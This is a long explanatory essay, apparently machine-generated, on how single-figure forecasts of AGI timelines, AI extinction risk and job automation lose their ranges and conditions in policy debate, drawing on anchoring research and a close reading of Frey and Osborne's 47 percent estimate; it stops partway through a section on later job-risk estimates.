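# How single-number forecasts of AI risk and timelines become fixed in policy debate

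## What a single forecast figure says and what it leaves out

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence concern when AI systems will reach some level of ability or how likely they are to do some kind of harm. Researchers, companies and survey respondents make these estimates, and politicians, officials and journalists repeat them, usually as a single number. The three best-known are a 10 percent chance that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work) by 2027, and 47 percent of American jobs at risk from automation.

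Statisticians call a number like this a point estimate, meaning a single value for an uncertain quantity, given without a range. It doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. Two people can both predict inflation of 2.5 percent next year when one is nearly certain and the other is mostly guessing. Purdue University's *Blurring the Dots to Enhance the Picture* points out that a reader who sees only the matching figures may assume both people are equally confident, and perhaps very confident.

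### One forecast, several headlines

A fuller answer is a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each possible outcome. Here is an invented example for an AI milestone, as a forecaster might have written it at the start of 2026.

| Period | Chance the milestone arrives in this period | Chance it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
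| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 11% | 54% |
| 2030 | 8% | 62% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 18% | 80% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 12% | 92% |
| Later or never | 8% | |

The mode is the single most likely value, here the year 2027, though the forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that the milestone arrives at some other time or never. The median is the value with half the probability on each side. It falls in 2029, because the cumulative probability is 43 percent at the end of 2028 and 54 percent at the end of 2029. For a range, a common choice is the middle 80 percent, which leaves out the earliest tenth of the probability and the latest tenth. Here that range runs from the first weeks of 2027 to around 2048, if the 12 percent for 2036 to 2050 is spread evenly over those years. The forecast has no average date, because part of the last 8 percent is the chance that the milestone never arrives.

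An editor could write a truthful headline from this forecast saying that the most likely year for the milestone is 2027, that it has a better than one in four chance of arriving by the end of 2027, that it will probably not arrive by then (72 percent), that it has an even chance of arriving by 2029, or that it has a one in five chance of not arriving until after 2035. Readers of the first and last headlines would think they came from opposing camps.

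In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It estimates when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo puts only a 27 percent chance on arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80 percent of the distribution runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord objects to summarizing this as "4 years" because nearly everyone would hear "between 3 and 5 years", when Kokotajlo allows a 10 percent chance of less than one year and another 10 percent of more than 25.

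Mixing up the statistics can even make an unchanged forecast appear to have changed. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects to press reports that compared the group's old mode with a newer median. In the invented table, the mode is 2027 and the median is 2029, so the same comparison would suggest a two-year delay even though the forecaster has not changed any entries.

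### What has to stand beside the number

Even the whole table is useless to someone who does not know what "the milestone" is. AGI has no agreed definition, and the proposed ones differ widely in what they require. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires an AI to equal or surpass a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills, and scores systems from 0 to 100 percent on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Kokotajlo's milestone, which uses top human experts as the standard, is a good deal harder to reach. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has spoken of a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes this definition for leaving out physical tasks.

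Whether AGI is still in the future depends on which definition is used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the educated-adult standard to systems that researchers tested in 2025 and finds that they fail it, because they combine wide knowledge with serious gaps, notably in storing long-term memories. Yet Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that frontier AI already counts as AGI. Ord would set the bar a bit higher but still finds the concept useful, much as "inside the cloud" is useful to hikers looking up at a mountain and less so once they are in the mist. That seems right for planning, but nobody can check a forecast date for AGI if the term isn't defined.

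Surveys of AI researchers have tried to be more exact by asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) took the idea from an earlier survey, which required only a machine that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, and made it much stricter. It said HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) kept that wording. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used a looser test for its main sample: machines that collectively beat the median paid human at more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks. A newspaper could fairly describe any of these as human-level AI. HLMI also concerns what machines could do, and the 2023 questionnaire told respondents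 to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so an HLMI date does not predict when people will lose their jobs.

Risk figures have the same problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, defined it in *Existential Risks* as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half covers futures in which billions of people are alive but humanity has permanently lost most of what it could have become. If existential risk is 10 percent, the chance that everyone dies could therefore be well below 10 percent. A technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) recommends sometimes talking about extinction risk instead, because everyone knows what extinction means.

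A single figure can also omit the time horizon. Without it, a 10 percent risk within a decade looks the same as a 10 percent risk within a century, but the yearly risk is about ten times higher in the first case. A risk of 10 percent per decade comes to about 65 percent over a century (1 − 0.9^10).

Many forecasts are also conditional on an assumption. Respondents to the HLMI questions had to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. A researcher who expects a war to wreck the semiconductor industry has to set that expectation aside, so the date they give will be earlier than the one they actually believe.

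A single forecast figure depends heavily on who is asked. In 2023, *AI Timelines* set out the views of three people who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the question: Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI; Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. All three forecast the same milestone, the point when AI could automate 99 percent of fully remote jobs, but their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively.

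If an organiser wants one figure from all three, somebody must pick a rule for combining them. The average of the three medians is 19 years and the middle one is 13. The choice can matter more with probabilities, as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows with a small example. If one expert puts an event at 10 percent and another at 1 percent, the ordinary average is 5.5 percent. If the second expert says 0.1 percent instead, a tenfold drop, the average falls only to 5.05 percent. The alternative is to convert each probability to odds, take the square root of their product and convert back, which gives 3.2 percent in the first case and 1.0 percent in the second. Neither rule is simply correct. The second responds far more to extreme answers, which is useful only if those answers can be trusted.

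### How a figure comes loose

The term "anchoring" is used for two separate processes. In psychology, it means the tendency of a person's numerical estimate to move toward a number they considered beforehand. Experimenters can measure this by showing people different numbers and comparing their estimates. In writing about policy, the term can also describe a debate that centres on a number, with advocates citing it, critics attacking it, and journalists reporting each new estimate as higher or lower than the old one. Climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, is a much-studied case. Lahn, in *Boundary Objects*, places it between models that few outsiders can follow and a policy process that needs certainty and simplicity.

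The term "anchoring" is best kept for a number's effect on a person's judgment. A "fixed figure" is a number that people keep using in public debate after they have stopped mentioning its source, range or conditions. Either can occur without the other. A minister may repeat "2027" every week without believing it, and a civil servant who saw the date once may move a private estimate toward it.

The invented forecast can become a fixed premise in a few steps, without anyone lying. The forecaster's answer is the whole table. A summary for a report gives the most likely year as 2027 and the median as 2029, and mentions a long tail. The headline writer has room for one date and chooses "AI milestone expected by 2027". Months later a legislator tells colleagues that experts expect the milestone by 2027, though the claim came from one forecaster and no one in the room could trace it back to the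 table. Finally someone argues that a law that takes three years to draft is pointless because the technology arrives in 2027. The discussion is now about the law, and people take the date as given, although the premise has a 28 percent chance of being true on the forecaster's own numbers.

Even before a survey is published, its headline date may not be one that any respondent gave. Respondents to the 2023 survey entered a few years or percentages, and the analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Papers that cite the survey may then report only one of its results. The researchers asked separately about automating all tasks and all occupations, which ought to produce much the same date, but the dates for even odds were 2047 and 2116. Adamczewski looked at 20 papers citing the results and found seven that reported either figure. Six gave only the date for tasks,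 which is 69 years earlier. The sample is small and comes from the first two pages of a Google Scholar search, but most of the citing authors were academics who could consult the original paper.

The economist Charles Manski names two of these stages in the typology he sets out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). "Media overreach" is premature or exaggerated public reporting of an analysis, and a "conventional certitude" is a prediction that people generally accept as true though it may not be. If 2027 becomes a conventional certitude and the year ends without the milestone, people will say the forecaster was wrong, although the table put the probability of that outcome at 72 percent.

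### Why officials ask for one number

Much of the pressure to give a single figure comes from the people who will use it. Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, recalls a fellow econometrician objecting that clients want a single number and have no use for a range. A former director of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what American bills will cost, expected Congress to be very unhappy if the office attached uncertainty to its predictions, so it mostly has not done so. In March 2010 the office and a congressional tax committee estimated that the Obama health care legislation would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. In 2017 they estimated that a bill to repeal part of it would save $337 billion. In their 2017 letter they acknowledged that the estimates were uncertain but gave no range. Members of both parties use these estimates, and the press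 largely takes them at face value.

Single numbers do help officials. When both sides accept the same number, they can debate the bill itself. Some procedures cannot use ranges. To apportion seats in the House of Representatives, for example, the Census Bureau has to settle on one population for each state. The law may also require regulators to give a plain verdict. The European food safety *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* lets assessors do this by agreeing in advance with decision-makers how close to 0 or 100 percent counts as certain, and by reporting "inconclusive" when they fall short. A single number is also easier to say aloud. In *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy*, a study of the debate over minimum alcohol prices, an academic complained that supporters quoted modelled estimates of lives saved with too much certainty, but did not expect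 a minister to announce 40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35.

Manski takes the coordination argument seriously but is much more skeptical of the claim that people cannot cope with uncertainty. Severe intolerance of uncertainty, the clinical condition that would support that claim, affects at most 3 to 7 percent of people over a lifetime, according to surveys of the broader anxiety disorder that includes it. Relying on a single number also leads to worse decisions. An official who acts as if the milestone will arrive in 2029 has nothing left to learn about its timing, and so has no reason to pay for early warning. The official also has no reason to split a budget between measures that would help by 2027 and institutions that take until 2040 to build, though the table gives real weight to both early and late arrival. An AI date does not have to go into a formula, as a census count does, so it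 lacks the best justification for giving a single number without a range.

But ranges create a problem too. Ord worries that a minister told that expert forecasts run from next year to mid-century will feel free to pick whichever date is convenient, since no expert has ruled it out. Forethought's essay compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not.

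## How strongly a stated number pulls later judgments

Psychologists have studied anchoring for more than fifty years, mostly with questions that have nothing to do with AI or government.

In the best-known experiment, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Each participant said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, then estimated the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who got a 10 and 45% among those who got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

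The anchoring index is the gap between the two groups' median estimates divided by the gap between the numbers they saw, here (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or 0.36. It is 0 if the number made no difference and 1 if estimates moved as far as the number did. Suppose the same index held for AI dates, and one group of officials first considered 2027 while another first considered 2047, the year by which the survey gave even odds of machines doing every task. Their median estimates would be about seven years apart (0.36 × 20). Because the index compares two anchors, it doesn't show how far either one moved people from what they would have said unprompted.

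People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. Both were far below the correct answer of 40,320, presumably because the students multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted upward too little.

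Anchoring can also affect forecasters who start from a best guess and work outward to a range. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, ranges that should have contained the true value 98 percent of the time missed it about 30 percent of the time, which Tversky and Kahneman attributed partly to anchoring. A range around an AI date may well be too narrow if the forecaster chose a most likely year first.

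Anchoring on one part of a problem distorts judgments about the whole. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time, than on a single draw with a 50 percent chance, even though the seven draws have only a 48 percent chance. They also prefer the 50 percent draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven such draws from a bag that is 10 percent red, though that has a 52 percent chance. If the same habit carries over to AI, people will overestimate the chance of meeting a timeline that needs seven likely breakthroughs in a row, and underestimate the chance of a disaster that could happen in any of seven unlikely ways.

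### Why it happens

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor, moves toward more plausible values and stops too early, usually at the near edge of the plausible range. If so, people who have less time should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four studies with 898 participants. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below a figure about half or twice the real one. The high hints produced estimates about 1,570 km longer on average than the low ones, but a two-minute limit did not significantly strengthen the effect. The other three studies found no effect of time either, and the researchers want to discard the current version of the model. That may be premature, because people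 with a time limit in the river study finished about twice as fast but reported feeling no more hurried than the others.

Another explanation is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. Someone who considers whether 65 percent could be right recalls facts that fit it, and those facts are still in mind when they give their own estimate. This account was long favoured, but Röseler and colleagues believe later experiments falsified it. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment (the researchers fixed their plan before collecting data) with 1,968 participants. The results also fit selective recall less well than adjustment.

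A third possibility is that the anchor changes how people use the response scale but not what they believe. After considering 65, a person may see 40 as fairly small and use it to express an impression they would otherwise have rated 25. This would be good news for policy, because an official's written estimate could move without any change in the official's view of AI. But this distortion should disappear once the person considers another number on the same scale. In *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021), participants compared thirteen objects with thirteen random anchors on one scale before estimating anything. Their estimates still leaned toward each object's own anchor.

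The last account treats anchoring as a reasonable inference. People usually have a reason for mentioning a number, so a listener may take it as a hint. The preregistered experiment gives this account some support, since anchors that were less informative about the answer had a weaker effect. Inference can't be the whole explanation, though, because people's estimates also move toward numbers they know are random.

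### How large the effect is, and for which numbers

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results from anchoring studies and finds an average Hedges' g of 0.825. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. If answers follow a bell curve, a g of 0.825 means that the average person shown a high number gives a higher answer than roughly 80 percent of people shown a low one. The effect stays large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results.

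Anchoring is strong in some situations and barely exists in others, so the average of 0.825 should not be treated as a constant. About 94 percent of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. A g value also does not translate into an anchoring index, because a group whose members give nearly the same answer can show a large g after moving only a few points.

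The strength of the effect depends greatly on the kind of number. The effect is weaker, and sometimes absent, when the anchor is random or measures something else, such as a price shown before a question about weight. It is also weak for incidental numbers, which people see but never compare with the thing they are estimating. In one well-known study, people gave higher estimates of the share of a new smartphone's sales that would come from its home region when the phone's model number was P97 than when it was P17. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* reports that a much larger replication found almost no effect (0.04), and a later meta-analysis by David Shanks and colleagues reached the same conclusion. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) describes a similar pattern in studies of what people will pay for goods, with strong early findings followed by weaker and less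 consistent ones.

A date offered as an answer to the question an official is considering is the kind of number that affects their view of AI, while a page number on a briefing probably has no effect.

Even an absurd number can pull later judgments. In *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, Orr and Guthrie give the example of asking whether San Francisco's average temperature is above or below 558 degrees, and expect even that to influence estimates. In the preregistered experiment, more extreme anchors had larger effects. Some courtroom studies, however, find that a plaintiff who demands a ridiculous sum loses credibility and gets less, while others find that the award still goes up.

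The meta-analysis and the preregistered experiment produced different results on incentives. Across the published studies, effects were smaller where people were rewarded for accuracy. When the experimenters assigned rewards themselves, the difference was small or zero, as it was with the wheel in 1974. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier paper that reported both pieces of work, notes this mismatch but finds agreement on extreme anchors, mental load, knowledge and debiasing. The experiment deserves more weight here because published studies that pay participants may differ from the rest in other ways, such as using more obviously random anchors, and a comparison across studies can't fully separate those differences from the effect of the money. High stakes alone therefore probably won't prevent a bad number from influencing an official's judgment.

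Evidence also conflicts on whether mental load, meaning a second task that occupies people's attention while they judge, strengthens anchoring. It did in the experiment with 1,968 people, but Röseler (2024) reports three replications, with 657 participants in all, in which it made no difference. It is therefore unclear whether a busy minister would be easier to anchor than a rested one.

### Professionals

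Expertise gives some protection against anchoring, though less than professionals tend to expect. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents visit a house in Tucson and value it. The agents' information packets differed only in the asking price. Agents who saw an asking price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The average valuations differed by $7,379 and the asking prices by $18,000, which gives an anchoring index of 0.41. For business students with no experience of the housing market, the index was 0.48.

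Lawyers and judges have been easier to study because so much of their work ends in a number. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, both laypeople and professionals. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in the studies with a control group and 0.91 in the others. The second figure is probably larger because those studies compared high anchors with low ones, which pull judgments in opposite directions. The researchers found some signs of publication bias, and only preliminary evidence that legal expertise or the anchor's relevance changes the effect.

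Damages have moved toward the sum the plaintiff asked for, a legal cap, and the award in a similar case on a television court show. Prison sentences have moved toward a prosecutor's demand, a journalist's suggestion and the opinion of a random computer science student. In a small experiment by Birte Englich and colleagues, German legal professionals sentenced a shoplifter after throwing dice that the experimenters had secretly loaded to total 3 or 9. The average sentences were about 5.3 and 7.8 months respectively, an index of 0.42. The participants threw the dice themselves, so they can hardly have thought the total had anything to do with the shoplifter.

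The economists Sean Campbell and Steven Sharpe compared forecasters' consensus predictions of monthly American statistics with the figures that later came out, and found that the predictions leaned toward the previous months' values. This looks like anchoring, but it is less convincing evidence than the studies of estate agents and lawyers, in which the experimenters chose the number. Nobody assigned the forecasters their anchors at random, and Dieter Hess and Sebastian Orbe later argued that Campbell and Sharpe's test goes wrong when forecasters have useful information beyond past values.

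### Competing numbers and ways to resist them

Policy debates rarely contain just one number. *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors* (2025) reports that people who saw both a low and a high anchor before answering gave estimates between those of people who saw only the low one and people who saw only the high one. The anchor they saw first had more influence. This held whether or not the anchors were plausible. When participants did an unrelated task after each anchor, the first anchor's advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

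An official who hears "2027" in the morning and a longer estimate in the afternoon might therefore give the two more equal weight than one who reads them in consecutive paragraphs, though none of these experiments used policy briefings. The pull of a single number may also weaken over time. *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* describes a study in which anchoring was stronger in immediate judgments than in judgments a week later, although people who hear a figure every week would have no such gap. The paper notes that little other research on delay exists.

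Warning people about anchoring does little to prevent it. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, Weber and Röseler (2025) explained anchoring to 78 participants and asked them not to let the numbers influence their answers. The anchors still shifted the answers to 14 of 17 questions, sometimes by a lot. The study had no unwarned group, so it can't show whether the warning helped a little. Röseler's replications tested warnings directly and found no effect.

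Weber and Röseler tried four ways of scoring individuals' susceptibility to anchoring, and none gave consistent results from one question to the next. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* found the same problem in a collection of more than 50,000 anchored estimates. Claims that some personality type resists anchoring therefore deserve little credence. Knowledge of the subject is a better guide, since people who felt they knew more about a question shifted their estimates less in the preregistered experiment.

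A more promising method is to consider the opposite, which means listing reasons the number might be wrong before giving an estimate. Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues tried this with German car dealers and mechanics valuing a used car. The suggested price had less influence on those who first had to give reasons against it. In both the large meta-analysis and the preregistered experiment, effects were smaller where researchers used some method of debiasing. For an AI date such as 2027, the method would mean asking why it could be too early and why it could be too late. Someone who looks only for reasons to expect a later date may settle on one that is too late.

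Another sensible precaution is for officials to write down their own estimate before seeing anyone else's. This takes almost no effort, and it lets them see later how far they moved and ask why. If the first number does have the most influence, it also helps that the first number is their own. But a private guess can be an anchor too. An official who writes "2050" with little evidence may give too little weight to a forecaster who has spent months on the question, so officials should write down their reasons and a range along with the date.

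### What to expect from an AI figure

The table shows what these findings imply for a number such as "AGI by 2027" or "a 10 percent chance of extinction", and whether anyone has tested the implication on AI forecasts.

| Prediction | Laboratory evidence | Evidence from AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| A figure offered as an answer to the question pulls harder than an unrelated number nearby | Strong | None from officials; extrapolated |
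| People who know little about the subject move most | Fairly good | Indirect: informed forecasters barely move toward each other |
| An extreme figure pulls harder than a moderate one | Good, apart from mixed courtroom results | Extrapolated |
| The first figure in a briefing outweighs later ones | One set of three experiments | Extrapolated |
| Numbers and answer formats inside a question change the answers | Good | Seen in AI researchers and the public, though anchoring may not be the only cause |
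| The pull weakens after a week or more | Thin | Extrapolated |

The judges come closest to a test on officials, and they were deciding sentences and damages, not forecasting a technology.

Tversky and Kahneman predicted that forecasts would depend on the format of the question. A forecaster can name the value that matches a given probability, or the probability that matches a given value. These tasks are logically equivalent, but forecasters tend to start from a best estimate in the first and from the stated value or even odds in the second. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to name values for 24 quantities at odds of 9 to 1, then showed the group's median values to other people and asked for the odds. If the format made no difference, the second group would have answered 9 to 1, but it answered 3 to 1.

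Surveys of AI researchers ask some people for the year by which a milestone has a 50 percent chance of arriving, and others for the chance that it arrives within a given number of years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found that the form of the question affected the answers to every prediction question, and it averaged the two forms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* again gave each form to half of the respondents. Anchoring is a likely reason for the difference, but these surveys were not designed to isolate it.

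The effect was far larger among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed American college graduates alongside the forecasting tournament described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The graduates' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. In a follow-up, people from the same sample gave their estimates as "1 in X" after seeing examples such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

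The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much of the drop each caused. Asking for a percentage encourages answers between 1 and 99, and examples such as lightning strikes encourage very small ones. Either way, the public's "2 percent" is not a settled belief that a survey can measure. A member of the institute's staff guessed that the tournament's own forecasters would be less sensitive to format, which sounds right.

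Preset answer ranges may have a similar influence. When the audience at a Harvard event was asked the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range. AI researchers who typed in their own numbers gave a median of 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the preset ranges among several possible reasons for the gap. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which could account for much of it.

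People who have already thought hard about the question are much harder to move. The same tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views. The institute then set up a smaller project, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, with 22 people in two camps, one putting the risk at 25 percent and the other at 0.1 percent. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says the participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic and barely converged.

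Neither project was an anchoring experiment. The participants already had views to defend, and some may have resisted changing them because they felt they belonged to a team. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that any stated number pulls everyone toward it. The people most at risk have no view of their own and must produce an estimate soon after hearing one. Many legislators and advisers who are new to AI are in that position.

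The anchoring indices from the wheel, estate agent and dice studies are all around 0.4, but these are famous results, which tend to show larger effects. For an official who has no prior view and must answer at once, 0.4 is a fair guess at the upper end of the range to plan for. Nobody has measured the index for officials estimating AI timelines, and it is probably much smaller for people with considered views.

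### When moving toward the number is sound

Sound learning and anchoring can move someone's estimate toward an expert's forecast by exactly the same amount, so the movement alone doesn't show which one occurred.

Suppose an official's best guess for some milestone is 2045, with a typical error of 12 years either way, and a forecaster says 2030. If the two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the best combined estimate gives the forecaster's date a weight of

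own error² / (own error² + forecaster's error²).

If the official thinks the forecaster's typical error is also 12 years, the forecast gets a weight of one half and the new estimate is about 2037 or 2038. If the official thinks it is 24 years, the weight is 144 / (144 + 576), or 0.2, and the new estimate is 2042. A number from a wheel of fortune gets a weight of zero. This arithmetic is only a rough guide because real AI forecasts have long tails, but it shows that how far the official moves toward a forecast should depend on how the forecaster's typical error compares with the official's own.

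By the same formula, moving 36 percent of the way toward another source's estimate is correct when that source's typical error is about a third larger than one's own. An index of 0.36 is therefore a bias in the wheel experiment but might be good judgment in a briefing from a careful forecaster. An official who is learning from a number will move less if it turns out to rest on a guess, and won't move at all if it concerns a different milestone. The order of two equally good forecasts shouldn't matter, and hearing "2027" for the fifth time shouldn't move the official again if all five reports go back to one scenario.

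*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that expert figures on extinction deserve very little weight, because extinction is too unlike any past event for anyone to work out its odds from experience, and no good theory exists to derive them from. This is a serious reason to distrust a stated 10 percent, but an equally good reason to distrust the official's own figure. The formula depends on how the two errors compare, so an official who has barely thought about the matter could be right to move some way toward a poor estimate from someone who has, while staying very unsure of the result. Karger makes a related case for publishing such numbers, which is that people who debate AI policy already rely on some view of how large the risk is, and a stated figure at least lets others see what that view is.

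## Finding out what was measured: 47 percent of jobs at risk

Officials need to know what a figure measures before deciding how much weight to give it. The claim that 47 percent of American jobs are at risk comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne. They estimated exposure, the share of work that technology could in principle do, but many people have taken the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs will disappear.

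### From 70 occupations to 702

The estimate starts with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of each occupation and rates the abilities it requires. Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, read the descriptions of the 70 occupations they felt most confident about and labelled each one by hand. They gave an occupation a 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do every task in it, provided enough data was available, and a 0 if not. The 37 occupations that got a 1 included cashiers, accountants and taxi drivers, while surgeons, lawyers and waiters were among the 33 that got a 0.

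To extend these labels to the other 632 occupations, they picked nine O*NET ratings of abilities and working conditions that they thought would make a job harder to automate. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces stood for the difficulty of handling objects in untidy surroundings. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creativity, and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social skill.

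An algorithm called a Gaussian process classifier then compared every occupation with the 70 labelled ones. It treats each occupation as a point whose position depends on its nine ratings. If the labelled points nearby are mostly 1s, the occupation gets a high probability of being automatable, and if they are mostly 0s it gets a low one. An occupation far from all the labelled points gets a probability close to 50 percent. A score near 50 percent can therefore mean that a job resembles both automatable and non-automatable jobs, or that it resembles none of the labelled jobs.

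Frey and Osborne trained the algorithm on half of the labelled occupations, used it to predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the algorithm ranks a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 above a randomly chosen occupation labelled 0. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The algorithm scored 0.894, against 0.827 for a simpler model.

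That is a good score, but it shows only how well the algorithm reproduces the group's opinions. If the group was wrong about accountants, the algorithm scored higher for repeating the mistake. The test was also easier than the real task, because the 70 occupations were the ones the group found clearest.

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, think the group was wrong to label accountants as fully automatable. O*NET's task list for accountants includes interviewing workers and recommending changes in a company's operations, which don't seem fully automatable. They also object to assuming that the data is available, since gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs. They found that the algorithm's probabilities of automation rise with all three ratings for handling objects, although high ratings were supposed to mark jobs as hard to automate. In Frey and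 Osborne's own results, manual dexterity likewise averages 22 in low-risk occupations and 36 in high-risk ones.

### Where the line falls

The 702 occupations employed about 138 million people in 2010. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its probability was at least 0.7 and low risk if it was below 0.3. On that basis 47 percent of employment was at high risk, 19 percent at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk.

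The 47 percent figure is therefore the share of jobs above a cutoff. If every job in a country went from a probability of 0.69 to 0.71, the share this method puts at high risk would rise from zero to 100 percent. Some large occupations are close to the cutoff. Housekeeping cleaners and delivery drivers, both at 0.69, fell just outside the 47 percent, while tire repairers, at 0.70, fell inside.

Coelli and Borland recalculated the share for other cut-offs and fitted two other statistical models to the same 70 labels and nine ratings. Their employment data leaves out the self-employed, so their share at the 0.7 cut-off differs slightly from the published 47 percent.

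| Cut-off for "high risk" | Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Simple model | More flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.6 | 59.7% | 55.7% | 56.3% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% | 46.5% |

Coelli and Borland point out that any cut-off is arbitrary. A cut-off of 0.9 instead of 0.7 would have produced a headline of 31 percent. But adding up the probabilities themselves, so that a job at 0.4 counts as four-tenths of a job, would give more than half of all employment, so the lower figure at 0.9 doesn't show that Frey and Osborne picked 0.7 to get an alarming result.

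### Whether it was a prediction

Frey and Osborne state that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out future wages and the price of machines, and they avoided predicting regulation or public resistance. They also used the mix of jobs in 2010 and didn't forecast how it would change.

Elsewhere in the paper, Frey and Osborne describe the jobs at risk as ones that could be automated "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two". They suggest reading the probability scale as "a rough timeline", and in the introduction they say they will argue that legal writing and truck driving will soon be automated.

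Five years later, Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote in *Automation and the future of work* that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and that they had given no timeline. The first claim is fair as far as job losses go, but the second is hard to accept, because "a decade or two" is a timeline, if a vague one. In the same article, they treat one of their scores as a successful prediction. The expert group had given waiters a 0 and the algorithm gave them 0.94, and Osborne and Frey write that the opening of a waiterless restaurant chain in 2016 proved the algorithm right.

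Some of the confusion began with the source. A journalist who wrote in 2013 that 47 percent of jobs could be automated within 20 years was summarizing the paper fairly, but writing that those jobs would be gone by then misrepresented it.

The scores were also a weak technical basis for a timeline, because they estimate the probability that a job is automatable, not when it will be automated. Some middling scores may reflect only a lack of similar labelled jobs. Frey and Osborne interpreted the clustering of scores near 0 and 1 as two waves of automation with a plateau between them. Coelli and Borland think the clusters probably come from the type of model and the nearly even split of 1s and 0s in the labels.

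### Why other teams got 9 and 14 percent

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that 9 percent of American jobs were at risk. A later OECD study put the share at 14 percent across its member countries. Both teams relied on Frey and Osborne's work to determine what machines could do, rather than asking a new group of experts. They changed the method for turning that information into a share of jobs.

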